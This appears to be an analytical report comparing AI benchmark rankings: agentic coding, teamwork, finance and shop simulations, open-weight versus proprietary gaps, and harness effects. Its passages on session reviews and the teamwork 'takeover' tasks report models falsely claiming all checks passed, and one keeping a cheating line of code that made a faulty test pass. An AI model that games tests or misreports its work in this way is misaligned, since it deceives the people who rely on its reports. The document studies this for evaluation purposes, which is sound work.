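There is also no direct evidence about how any of the vendors trained their models. The session reviews point to another possible cause of Gemini's fall. They describe skipped steps, false reports that all checks had passed, and edits that corrupted files. Only 153 of Gemini's 194 calls to the file-editing tool succeeded (79%), compared with 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and four of Gemini's 32 sessions timed out. Gemini may be unreliable with tools in general or a poor fit for Explyt's harness, and a ranking from one harness can't show which.

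A model's score also depended on how Explyt accessed it. GLM-5.1 scored 67.3 when Explyt ran it on its own machines and 60.6 through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other companies. That difference is enough to move it two places in the ranking.

Most of the score depends on a single language model's judgement, and no formal study has compared its grades with people's. Podivilov and colleagues mention informal trials in which the judge agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, but they call the trials small and preliminary. Explyt makes a stronger claim in its blog post, where it describes agreement with the judge as "consistently higher".

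Judges can also favour models from their own vendor. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same pairs of sessions by the two models, they disagreed on the winner in 23% of comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons each judge preferred its own family's model, and in 5% each preferred the other's. Such a bias would not explain why Claude Opus 4.7 came first, because an OpenAI model was the judge for the main ranking.

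Mimo and Gemini also did badly on the automated checks, so their falls do not depend on the judge either. Twelve models ran in Explyt's harness, not counting Kimi K2.6, because a fault at OpenRouter affected its tool calls. Mimo had the lowest pass rate of the twelve, 62.5%, and Gemini the fourth lowest, 71.9%. Opus's rise depends more on the judge, since Opus passed the checks in 26 of its 32 sessions, while each DeepSeek model passed in 28.

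Sixteen scenarios are a small sample for conclusions about coding assistants in general. Five runs of GLM-5.1 had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, but that measures only the variation between runs on these scenarios. The size of the rank gaps also depends on how one calculates them. Explyt's blog post, dated six days before the paper, gives a gap of six places for both Mimo and Gemini, although its AgentLens scores are the same as the paper's. Both versions give the same direction for the gaps, so the direction is more reliable than the size.

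### Questions about what an agent should do

*AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan et al., 2026) found moderate agreement between general tests and 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations agents face. For example, a model might see a phone screenshot and have to choose where to tap to delete an account. The questions come from 23 existing datasets and are split equally among web agents, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. The model takes no actions and uses no tools, so this is a question-and-answer test about agentic work, not an agentic benchmark. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest of the 22 models, with 58.5% correct.

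An earlier benchmark, *APTBench* (2025), used a similar method on models that had completed only the first stage of training and could not yet work as agents. It turned agent tasks and successful runs into multiple-choice and text-completion questions. Scores on these questions predicted the finished models' performance as agents better than scores on general tests did.

Gupta and colleagues ran some of their 22 models on parts of three general tests and calculated the rank correlation of each with AgentVQA.

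| General test | What it asks about | Questions used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | University subjects, with images | 250 | 0.67 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science | 150 | 0.59 |
| ChartQAPro | Charts | 250 | 0.44 |

They describe the agreement as moderate to weak and conclude that strength in general visual reasoning does not reliably predict agentic competence.

Part of the disagreement is noise. On 150 questions, a model that answers 80% correctly has a standard error of 3.3 points. AgentVQA has more questions and a standard error of about 1.6 points, but seven of its 22 models scored between 46.0% and 48.6%, so chance largely determines their order.

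Correlations of 0.67 and 0.59 are not unusually low either. Epoch AI's median for benchmarks from different categories was 0.68, even with a wide range of models. Gupta and colleagues do not report how well the three general tests agree with each other on the same models, which one would need to know to show that agentic questions are a special case. One of their examples suggests that the general tests also disagree with each other, since Qwen3.8 27B came first on GPQA-Diamond but sixth on MMMU-Pro.

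Rankings also differ between agentic domains. Across all 22 models, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.71 between web agents and games, and 0.59 between web agents and spatial planning. Kimi K3 came third in games but 16th in web agents, where its score of 22% was below the 25% expected from guessing. Each domain has only 200 questions, so noise lowers these correlations somewhat. Even so, switching from one kind of agentic question to another can change the ranking about as much as switching to a general test.

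The agreement was much closer with SpatialWorld, an interactive benchmark that tests agents on similar work in simulated environments. Over 12 models, its ranking on physical tasks correlated at 0.895 with the ranking on AgentVQA's spatial planning questions. The correlations with the other four domains were lower. A set of questions can therefore rank models in nearly the same order as a real agentic benchmark when both cover the same kind of task. The result supports using the spatial planning questions as a cheap substitute for SpatialWorld, but not using the other 800 questions as a substitute for agentic tests in general.

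### Teamwork

The comparison by Wu and colleagues is the easiest to check because they list both scores for all 17 models. The ordinary correlation between teamwork scores and the Intelligence Index was 0.92 (95% interval 0.87 to 0.97), so differences in the index account for 85% of the variation in teamwork scores. The correlation was 0.85 for the ten models that also had an index score at the lighter reasoning setting Wu and colleagues tested.

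Such close agreement is surprising because each model's teamwork score counts only the tasks that it can solve alone when it has all the facts. This rule is meant to separate teamwork from ability at the task itself, yet models with a higher index still did better. This may be partly because they notice more. In tasks that required taking the initiative, for example, weaker models usually failed because they never noticed that a colleague needed help.

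Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests only question answering, also had a correlation of 0.92 with teamwork. Across the whole range of models, they therefore predicted teamwork as well as the index did, even though 40% of the index is agentic tests.

The rank correlation is 0.89 over all 17 models but −0.66 over the top six. The overall correlation can still be high because the same six models lead both rankings. Whatever their order within the top six, both rankings place each of them above each of the other eleven, which accounts for 66 of the 136 pairs of models, or almost half.

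The table shows the six in order of their index score. The expected score comes from a straight line fitted to all 17 models.

| Model | Index | Teamwork | Expected teamwork | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.6 | 71.0 | 72 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56.0 | 65.2 | 70 | −5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53.4 | 65.3 | 67 | −1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.7 | 76.5 | 66 | +11 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52.6 | 76.6 | 66 | +11 |
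| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.8 | 74.5 | 65 | +10 |

Claude Opus 5.5, the index leader, ranks fourth on teamwork, even though its teamwork score is almost exactly what its index score predicts. Three models from Google and OpenAI passed it by scoring about ten points higher than predicted.

All three Anthropic models in the table rank above the other three on the index and below them on teamwork, which accounts for nine of the eleven pairs that change order. The models in each of the other two pairs differ by only 0.1 points on teamwork. The reversal is therefore close to a single difference between two groups of models, rather than six independent pieces of evidence. It does not extend to all the models from these vendors. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, scored about four points less than predicted, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was within a point of its prediction.

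Noise in the teamwork scores is unlikely to explain the whole reversal. The six scores have 95% intervals of about ±4 points, which gives them a reliability of about 0.86. The exact position of Opus is less certain. Its 5.6-point gap behind Gemini is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 3.5-point gap behind Sol could be. The index is also somewhat uncertain, since Astra and Sol rank second and third on its next version.

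Much of the gap between Opus and the three models ahead of it comes from the takeover tasks, one of the eight kinds of teamwork. In these tasks, the model continues a session in which a weaker model has cheated or written a false record, and it should find the problem, repair it and tell the team. Opus scored 64, Astra 84, Sol 89 and Gemini 98. In one run, the earlier model had added a line of code that returned a wrong answer so that a faulty test would pass. Opus recognised that the test was wrong but kept the line and reported that all tests passed, while Astra deleted the line and left the test failing. In a similar task, where the earlier model had changed the test itself, Opus restored the test and Astra did not. Without the takeover tasks, Opus would still rank fourth, but the rank would mean much less because its average of about 72 would be less than two points behind Gemini and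 Sol and about three behind Astra.

Wu and colleagues also emphasise that models with nearly the same general capability differ by up to 11 points as teammates. Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon are 0.8 points apart on the index and 11.3 points apart on teamwork, far more than chance would explain given their intervals. But this is the largest difference among the seven pairs within one index point. The next largest, 11.2 points, also involves Fable. In the other five pairs, the teamwork scores differ by 0.1 to 5.8 points. A buyer choosing between two models with similar index scores can expect their teamwork scores to differ by a few points in most cases, and occasionally by much more.

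### What the comparisons have in common

The best general model was not bad at agentic work in any of these comparisons. Opus 5.5 did as well at teamwork as its index predicts, and the models that fell furthest on AgentLens were in the middle of the general ranking or somewhat above it. Claude Opus 5 ranked first on both measures in the small comparison on SAEScientist-Bench. The evidence that leaders fall behind mostly shows that several models with similar general scores rank in a different order on a particular kind of work.

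The disagreement tends to be larger when a benchmark rewards something other than completing the task. Scores on seven of the eight kinds of teamwork correlate with the Intelligence Index at 0.75 to 0.95. The exception is handling conflict, at −0.34. In those tasks the model divides resources with a teammate who pushes for a worse deal and threatens to walk away. The leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI found the best division every time when they worked alone, but in only 14% of runs with the pushy teammate, usually because they gave in. With 17 models, a correlation of −0.34 could be chance, so it does not prove that more capable models are worse at handling conflict, though it is clearly different from the other seven correlations.

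Grading the same work differently can also change the ranking. A separate project, also called *AgentLens*, examines how coding agents reach solutions that pass the tests and identifies "lucky" passes. The share of lucky passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. Some models moved by as many as five places when ranked by the quality of their process instead of their pass rate. That is a larger shift than Podivilov and colleagues found between their benchmark and the general index, even though this list was shorter and the tasks stayed the same.

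Similarity between the tasks also seems to matter, although the evidence is thinner. Results on the spatial planning questions in AgentVQA agree best with those on an interactive test of spatial work. But the ranking of coding assistants agrees best with a test of office work, and the Humanity's Last Exam result shows that a test can predict agentic scores without resembling the tasks. Similar tasks probably matter most for telling apart models with similar general ability, but a correlation over a wide range of models cannot show this.

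The studies also differ in how much their rankings depend on a particular setup. AgentVQA uses no harness, so tool problems cannot have affected its scores. About a third of the teamwork tasks give models files and tools, and in those tasks every model has the same teammates and tools. In the coding sessions, models depend on the harness for nearly everything they do, and these sessions produced the largest rank gaps relative to the number of models. This is only weak evidence that harnesses cause some of the disagreement, because the coding sessions also had the fewest scenarios and relied most on a model's judgement.

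### Whether authors have a reason to report low correlations

The makers of a new benchmark have to explain why anyone should run it. A low correlation with existing tests helps them do this, because a benchmark that ranked models in the same order as a cheaper test would add little to a leaderboard. Gupta and colleagues say they compared the rankings "to validate the benefit of a specialized agentic benchmark". The teamwork paper's abstract mentions the difference of up to 11 points between similar models, but the correlation of 0.92 appears only in an appendix. Both figures are correct, but a reader of the abstract would probably expect the two rankings to disagree more than they do.

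Benchmark makers can also have a reason to report a high correlation, because it suggests that their test measures something real. Gupta and colleagues cite the correlation of 0.895 for SpatialWorld for this purpose, and Tan and colleagues describe 0.8 over four models as strong agreement. Benchmark makers may therefore want both a low correlation with general tests and a high one with tests of similar work. They also choose which tests and models to include and which results to emphasise, so a published correlation may be less typical than it looks, even if it was calculated correctly.

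This is a reason to expect some bias, not evidence that anyone has withheld a result. Measuring the bias would require the correlations for benchmarks whose makers never published any. Epoch AI's figures offer a partial check, because Epoch calculated them for many pairs of benchmarks at once and had no need to show that any particular benchmark was different. AgentVQA's correlations are similar to or lower than Epoch's median across categories, and the teamwork correlation is well above it. Only the negative correlations from the coding sessions are far outside the usual range, and they are based on eleven models. Three studies are too few to tell whether low correlations are more likely to be published.

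Podivilov and colleagues include a table of how all the public evaluations correlate with each other. These mostly agree strongly, while the paper's own ranking differs from them, which is harder to dismiss as ordinary disagreement between tests. However, Artificial Analysis produced all the public scores with its own procedures, while Explyt used a different harness and partly different providers. The public tests may agree with each other partly because the same organisation ran them.

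## Comparing the spread within one vendor with the gap between open-weight and proprietary models

Buyers often choose between open-weight and proprietary models before they look at particular models. That helps only if the difference between the two groups is larger than the ordinary variation among models. In the teamwork comparison by Wu and colleagues, the best proprietary model scored 16.7 points more than the best open-weight one, while OpenAI's own proprietary models were up to 33.1 points apart. The first gap is between the best models in each group, and the second is between the best and weakest models in one family, so comparing them doesn't show that the vendor's product line matters twice as much.

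### Three ways to measure the gap

The simplest open-proprietary gap is the best proprietary score minus the best open-weight score. It suits a buyer who would use the leading model of either type. However, it uses only two models' scores. It also depends on how many models of each type the evaluators tested, because the best of a large group tends to beat the best of a small one. If 11 proprietary and 7 open-weight models came from the same normal distribution, the best proprietary model would lead by 0.23 standard deviations on average.

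Comparing the median open-weight score with the median proprietary score shows how typical models differ and limits the influence of a single outlier. The result depends on which weak models the evaluators include. If they test every available open-weight model but only the flagships of proprietary vendors, they will find a large gap between the medians.

A third method compares each open-weight model with the best proprietary model available when the open-weight model came out, then averages the differences. The gap can also be measured as the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a proprietary model's score. Both versions require scores for older proprietary models, which many benchmarks lack. Wu and colleagues tested only current models, 13 of which came out in September or October 2026. In their data, every record up to July 2026 belongs to an open-weight model only because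 they did not test the proprietary models of that time.

All three methods need a rule for which models count as open-weight. Wu and colleagues count Kimi K3.1 Pro, which leads their open-weight group with 59.9 points. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights in October 2026, so the best model a buyer could download then was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with 50.8 points. Counting only models that were available to download widens the gap with proprietary models from 16.7 points to 25.8.

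### Range and standard deviation

The within-vendor spread also has more than one definition. The range, which is the vendor's best score minus its worst, is easy to understand but grows with the number of models tested. For normally distributed scores, the expected range is about 1.1 standard deviations for two models, 1.7 for three, 2.1 for four and 2.3 for five. A vendor with five models on a leaderboard will therefore seem to have about twice the spread of a vendor with two, even if their models vary equally.

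The standard deviation does not have this problem, or only slightly, but with two or three models it is very uncertain. It is better to pool the vendors:

$$s_{\text{within}}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum (y-\bar y_{\text{vendor}})^2}{M-V}}$$

Here *y* is a model's score, *M* is the number of models and *V* is the number of vendors. Vendors with a single model add nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

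### Splitting the total variation

A gap or a range uses only some of the scores in a table. To use them all, one can divide each model's distance from the overall average into three steps: from the overall average to the average for its access type (open-weight or proprietary), from there to its vendor's average, and from there to its own score. Squaring the steps and adding them up over all models gives

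$$\sum(y-\bar y)^2=\sum(\bar y_{\text{access}}-\bar y)^2+\sum(\bar y_{\text{vendor}}-\bar y_{\text{access}})^2+\sum(y-\bar y_{\text{vendor}})^2$$

Dividing each part by the total gives the share of variation associated with access type, with vendor within access type, and with model within vendor. A vendor that releases both open-weight and proprietary models, such as OpenAI, counts as two vendors.

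The vendor share needs to be compared with chance, because even small, arbitrary groups have different averages. Repeatedly shuffling the scores among models of the same access type gives the average share expected by chance. Only the excess over that average is evidence that vendors differ.

Measurement error adds to all three parts of the split. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models run a simulated shop ten times each. Differences between runs of the same model accounted for 35% of the variation in the 150 individual results, but the ten-run averages have a reliability of 0.944, so noise makes up only about 6% of the variation in them. A split based on single runs would have counted much of the run-to-run noise as differences between models.

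### A worked example with 18 models

The teamwork scores at the lightest reasoning setting suit this calculation because five vendors have at least two models of the same access type.

| Vendor | Access | Scores | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proprietary | Claude Opus 5.5 71.0, Fable 5.1 65.3, Sonnet 5.5 65.2, Haiku 5.5 51.7 | 19.3 | 8.2 |
| OpenAI | Proprietary | GPT-6 Astra 76.5, GPT-6.1 Sol 74.5, GPT-6 Luna 43.4 | 33.1 | 18.6 |
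| Google | Proprietary | Gemini 4 Argon 76.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash 51.5 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| One model each | Proprietary | Grok 4.7 55.6, Mistral Large 4 44.5 | – | – |
| Moonshot | Open-weight | Kimi K3.1 Pro 59.9, Kimi K3 45.9 | 14.0 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek | Open-weight | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 50.8, V4 Pro 39.4 | 11.4 | 8.1 |
| One model each | Open-weight | GLM-5.3 45.8, Nemotron 3 Ultra 30.6, gpt-oss-120b 19.1 | – | – |

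The gap between open-weight and proprietary models is 16.7 points for the best models and 19.4 for the medians. The five within-vendor ranges average 20.6 points, and the pooled standard deviation is 13.1. The within-vendor spread therefore looks larger than the gap when measured by range, but smaller when measured by standard deviation. Anthropic has a larger range than Moonshot but a smaller standard deviation, because Anthropic has four models in the table and Moonshot has two.

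A fairer comparison uses pairs of models for both the within-vendor spread and the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. Two models from the same vendor and of the same access type differ by 14.6 points on average, while a proprietary and an open-weight model differ by 21.7. The proprietary model scores higher in 66 of the 77 possible pairs (86%).

Access type accounts for 39% of the variance in scores, vendor for 30%, and differences between models from the same vendor for 31%. Shuffling the scores within each access type would give vendor a 31% share on average, so this table contains no evidence that vendor predicts scores beyond what access type does. The share for access type is far above the 6% that a random division of the models would produce, but it depends on the old models in the table. Without gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it falls to 32%, and differences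 between models from the same vendor become the largest share, at 44%.

Wu and colleagues report that open-weight models trail proprietary ones by 31.2 points. That is the difference between the average of five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and the average of all seven open-weight models. Using all 11 proprietary models reduces the gap to 19.8 points. The larger figure is correct as the distance from the flagships, but much of it comes from comparing selected proprietary models with an unselected group of open-weight ones.

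Reasoning effort also changes the gap between the best open-weight and proprietary models. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.2 at high effort, the highest score in the study, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's best score was 59.9. The gap is 22.3 points if each model may use its best setting. Kimi did worse at high effort, scoring 56.1. When both models use the same setting, the gap is 16.7 points at the lightest effort and 26.1 at high effort.

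### What makes one vendor's models differ

A vendor's product line includes models of different sizes, prices and ages, run at several reasoning settings. The within-vendor spread reflects all of these differences, so it does not measure how consistent a vendor is.

Within a vendor, teamwork scores differ mostly by price tier. Excluding the cheap models reduces the range from 33.1 to 2.0 points for OpenAI (without Luna) and from 19.3 to 5.8 for Anthropic (without Haiku). All six of the remaining models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's top tier score above Kimi K3.1 Pro. For a buyer considering only expensive models, the gap between open-weight and proprietary models is therefore larger than the differences within a vendor, but a buyer with a small budget may do better with Kimi than with Luna or Haiku.

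The effect of model tier varies with the task. On the November 2026 leaderboard of *Finance Agent*, a benchmark of financial analysts' work run by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 65.4% at $1.64 per test and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.5% at $4.83. Anthropic's cheapest current model and its best were only about four points apart.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate, because vendors of proprietary models rarely publish it and price is an imperfect substitute. A newer model in a cheaper line can also beat an older one in a more expensive line. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 11 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on teamwork and 8 points higher on Finance Agent.

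Release date has a clearer effect in *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), where a model runs online stores for a simulated year and tries to turn ¥100,000 into as much money as possible. The paper tested four of Alibaba's Qwen models five times each. Average final assets rose with every release, from about ¥1,000 for Qwen3.5-Plus, through ¥47,000 and ¥165,000, to ¥416,000 for Qwen3.8-Max-Preview. The releases also differ in tier, since the first two are Plus models and the last two are Max. The pattern doesn't hold for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which earned almost the same amount.

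The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's two models therefore differ by about 20 percentage points, while Opus 5.5 roughly ties with a competitor's model. Some of that difference may come from Fable 5.2's later release, since scores have risen quickly from the 2.5% that the best agent achieved when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). None of the three models is open-weight, so these figures show how much one vendor's models can differ, but not whether that difference exceeds the gap between open-weight and proprietary models.

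Reasoning effort usually has a smaller effect than tier. In the teamwork study, high effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points. But Fan and colleagues found a much larger effect in the opposite direction. The open-weight model GLM 5.2 finished the simulated year with ¥301,000 at high effort and ¥115,000 at maximum effort. This ¥186,000 difference is almost as large as the gap of about ¥190,000 between that benchmark's median proprietary and median open-weight models. Each setting had only five runs, but the difference is nearly three times its standard error.

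A table of 9 to 18 models is too small to estimate all these influences at once, so evaluators need pairs that differ in one respect, such as two tiers released together or one model at two settings.

### The same calculation on other benchmarks

The next table applies the same method to six benchmarks. The last column gives the share of proprietary–open pairs in which the proprietary model scored higher. The variance shares are percentages and may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

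| Benchmark | Models | Gap between best | Gap between medians | Access | Vendor | Model | Proprietary higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance | 9 | 2.8 points | 2.9 points | 0 | 42 | 58 | 67% |
| Finance Agent | 15 | 2.4 points | 2.1 points | 5 | 66 | 29 | 68% |
| E-Commerce Bench | 17 | ¥1,015,000 | ¥190,000 | 26 | 45 | 30 | 77% |
| Teamwork | 18 | 16.7 points | 19.4 points | 39 | 30 | 31 | 86% |
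| Business Arena | 15 | $76,000 | $69,000 | 43 | 34 | 23 | 89% |
| AgencyBench | 9 | 17.9 points | 15.5 points | 77 | 23 | 0 | 100% |

*FrontierFinance* (Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) has the smallest share for access type. It tested nine models in the same harness on 220 investment-research questions, such as which American companies have exposure to robotics. Three language models voted on whether each report met each of a list of criteria, which averaged 52 per question, and a model's score is the average share of criteria its reports met. Claude Fable 5 led with 49.2%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 46.8% and the open-weight Kimi K3 with 46.4%. Kimi cost $0.90 per question, compared with $4.06 for Fable.

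Access type accounts for 0% of the variation in the table partly because of one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 30.5%, almost 16 points below Gemini 3.6 Flash from the same vendor, and pulled the proprietary average down to the open-weight one. It also wrote the shortest answers, about half as long as those of the leading models. Without it, access type would account for 31% of the variation. The gap between the best proprietary model and the best open-weight model would still be 2.8 points. That gap is uncertain because, if scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 30 points, each model's average has a standard error of 2 points.

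Matching by release date gives a somewhat larger gap. Zhang and colleagues compared the leading models of each type over time and found an average difference of 4.8 points. They also say that open-weight models match proprietary quality within two months of release. Kimi K3 took 1.6 months to beat Claude Opus 4.8, but Claude Fable 5 had already come out by then, and Kimi did not match it. The two months are therefore the delay behind a particular proprietary model, not the best one.

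The results on Finance Agent are similar. The leaderboard does not label which models are open-weight, but the teamwork study does, and it includes 15 of the leaderboard's 38 highest-ranked entries (counting a dated release of DeepSeek V4 Pro). Among those 15, the gap is 2.4 points. Over the whole list, Claude Fable 5.2 leads DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 4.0 points, and the true gap is smaller if any model ranked between them is open-weight.

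Vendor is much more informative than access type here. Every Anthropic and Google model in the top 38 scored at least 65.1%, while OpenAI's best, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 61.8% and ranked 21st. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 both beat all of OpenAI's models. The vendor share of 66% is well above the 44% that shuffling would give. The choice of models does not explain the contrast with teamwork, because on the teamwork tasks the same 15 models give 23% for access type, 19% for vendor and 58% for model within vendor. (Zhang and colleagues adapted their harness from Vals AI's, so the two finance benchmarks are not fully independent evidence that the gap in finance is small.)

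The two shop simulations, both from teams at Alibaba, have larger gaps. In *E-Commerce Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with an average of ¥1,431,000, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, finished with ¥416,000. Money compounds over the simulated year, which widens the differences between the top models. The best proprietary and open-weight models are ¥1,015,000 apart, but the medians of the two groups differ by only about ¥190,000, so the reported gap could vary by a factor of five depending on how it is defined. The table counts GLM 5.2 once, at its better setting.

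In *Business Arena*, models trade for 30 simulated days with $80,000 of starting capital. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with $188,000, and Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model with $112,000. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 14th of 18 entries, behind six open-weight models. Switching shop simulations can therefore change a model's rank more than its status as open-weight or proprietary would suggest.

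Fan and colleagues list Qwen3.7-Max as open-weight, while Pan and colleagues list it as proprietary. It scored far below the other proprietary models in *Business Arena*. Because there are so few models, moving this one to the open-weight group would raise the share of variation explained by access type from 43% to 61%, although the gap between the two groups' best models would not change.

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of the six in which the scores of proprietary and open-weight models do not overlap. Its results, published in January 2026, cover 138 tasks, mostly in software development. GPT-5.2 led with 56.5%. The weakest proprietary model, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 44.3%, and the best open-weight model, GLM-4.6, scored 38.6%. Only Anthropic had two models in the comparison, 1.3 points apart, so the results give almost no evidence of the usual spread within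 one vendor.

The size of the gap between open-weight and proprietary models depends on the kind of work. The best proprietary model led the best open-weight one by 39 points on code generation and 37 on research, but by only 1.5 points on building games, where GLM-4.6 beat GPT-5.2.

### Have open-weight models nearly caught up?

The strongest case that open-weight models have been catching up with proprietary ones comes from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic work) and uses different benchmarks for each, since old tests no longer separate new models. It measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading proprietary model of each era. In the reasoning era, a version of DeepSeek R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the agentic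 era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era.

The direction is plausible, but the halving is less certain. It rests on three eras with different tests, and the last step depends on which model starts the agentic era. The catch-up time fell by 44% if that model is Claude Opus 4.5 and by 29% if it is GPT-5.2. Open-weight models also had less distance to close in the second era, which they started 12.1 points behind, compared with 35.8 points in the first. Most importantly, the method measures how quickly open-weight models reach a fixed target, and proprietary vendors may have released something better by then.

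Cloutier and colleagues prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, even though Kimi K3 scores higher on their combined measure of agentic work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's products and largely to the limits of benchmarks. Fable also did better than Kimi in other tests, but by very different margins. Kimi trailed by 2.8 points in *FrontierFinance*. It finished with about two thirds as much money as Fable in *Business Arena* and one third as much in *E-Commerce Bench*.

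In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) argues that a single number does not show which abilities it covers. Proprietary vendors are moving into specialised work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where training data are more private than for programming, and Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle to keep up there. One reason is the market for training environments, the simulated workplaces in which models practise tasks. Lambert says the leading American companies pay very high prices for new environments, while their followers, often in China, buy them later at a discount. The followers could then catch up on established kinds of work but would remain behind on new ones. Lambert also calls the open-weight models "genuinely strong" and rejects the idea that their results come only from training for benchmarks.

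Lambert wrote in April 2026 that evidence on specialised work was very limited. The newer results only partly support the prediction, because finance is specialised work and the gap there was 2 to 4 points. Keeping the tasks private doesn't always produce a large gap either. Open-weight models are close behind on Finance Agent, for which Zhang and colleagues count only 27 public examples.

The teamwork study allows a more direct check, because Wu and colleagues kept 80 of its 240 tasks private. Proprietary models outscored open-weight ones by an average of 20.6 points on the public tasks and by slightly less, 18.5 points, on the private ones. This does not settle whether older public tests inflate some models' scores, since the benchmark was new and vendors had not had time to train on its public tasks. But it does mean that a large gap can also appear on public tasks when they involve work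 that open-weight models do badly.

The gap between open-weight models and the five flagship models depended on the kind of teamwork tested. Open-weight models resisted a teammate's unsafe requests in 75% of tests, compared with at least 93% for each flagship. The gap was much larger when a model had to look for a problem nobody had pointed out. On tests that required asking teammates for missing facts, open-weight models passed 30% and the flagships 88%. On tests that required taking the initiative, open-weight models passed 16% and the flagships 73%. Wu and colleagues suspect this is because many open-weight models learn from the outputs of stronger models, which passes on their style more readily than their abilities. They did not test this explanation.

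The shop simulations also require models to notice changes that no instruction mentions, while the finance benchmarks consist of definite questions. This could explain why the gap is large in one group and small in the other. The pattern comes from only five benchmarks and I would not have predicted it, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

### When the access label is a useful guide

In five of the six tables, scores vary more within the open-weight and proprietary groups than between them. AgencyBench is the exception. A buyer who can find a model's score on the relevant work should therefore use that score and ignore whether the model is open-weight or proprietary. This matters most in finance, where choosing "a proprietary model" for the research in *FrontierFinance* could mean getting one that scored 49.2% or one that scored 30.5%. Ruling out open-weight models would exclude the one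 that came within three points of the leader at less than a quarter of its cost.

The open-weight or proprietary label is more useful when no score exists for the particular model. On work like the teamwork tasks or *Business Arena*, guessing that a proprietary model will beat an open-weight one would have been right for 86% to 89% of pairs. The guess is more reliable between expensive models of about the same age, because price tier and release date then add less to the spread within each vendor. It is much less reliable between two cheap models, or between an old proprietary model and a new open-weight one.

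Some buyers must use open-weight models, for example because their data must stay on their own machines. They need the scores of the models they can download, and they can use the gap between the best open-weight and best proprietary models to see how much performance they give up. In October 2026, that gap was 25.8 points on teamwork and, among the 15 models with known labels, 2.4 points on Finance Agent.

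## Separating the model from its harness, step limits and computing resources

A score on the relevant work is more useful to a buyer than an open-weight or proprietary label, but it measures the model and its setup together. The same model can do better or worse in different software, with more or fewer steps, or on a different computer. If a benchmark's setup suits some models better than others, a model that leads on general benchmarks can fall behind without being worse at the work. Evaluators can test for this by changing the setup while keeping the models and tasks the same.

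### How a harness can favour one model

A harness changes the ranking only if it helps some models more than others. One reason it might is that each model handles some tool formats better than others, partly because models were trained on different ones. If a harness's editing tool expects an unfamiliar format, a model that programs well can still fail the task because its edits don't go through.

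The way a harness presents its tools also affects scores. *OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested agents on 420 office tasks in Chinese, such as finding the head of a department and switching on that person's out-of-office message. To pass, an agent must give a correct answer and leave the company's database in the correct state. One version of the interface shows the model all 135 to 198 available functions at once, while the other makes it search for the ones it needs. In a harness called OpenClaw, switching to search raised Qwen3.6-Max's score from 54.0% to 65.2%. In another, DeepAgents, the same switch lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's score from 67.9% to 58.3%.

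A harness can also catch a model's mistakes. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, ran six models on 580 short scenarios, such as calendar and customer-service requests, and then added three checks to one of the harnesses. Before each tool call, the checks look for wrong arguments, forgotten tools and needless calls, and send the model feedback if they find a problem. They raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 7.7 points and GPT-5.2 Pro's by 2.8, which would cut GPT's lead in that harness from 6.6 points to 1.7. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, performs the checks, so it accounts for some of the improvement.

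### Running the same models in several harnesses

Running every model in every harness, on the same tasks and at the same reasoning effort, helps separate the model's effect from the harness's. These pass rates from OfficePrism with the search interface illustrate the method with two models and two harnesses. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

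| | ReAct | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 63.3% | 72.6% |

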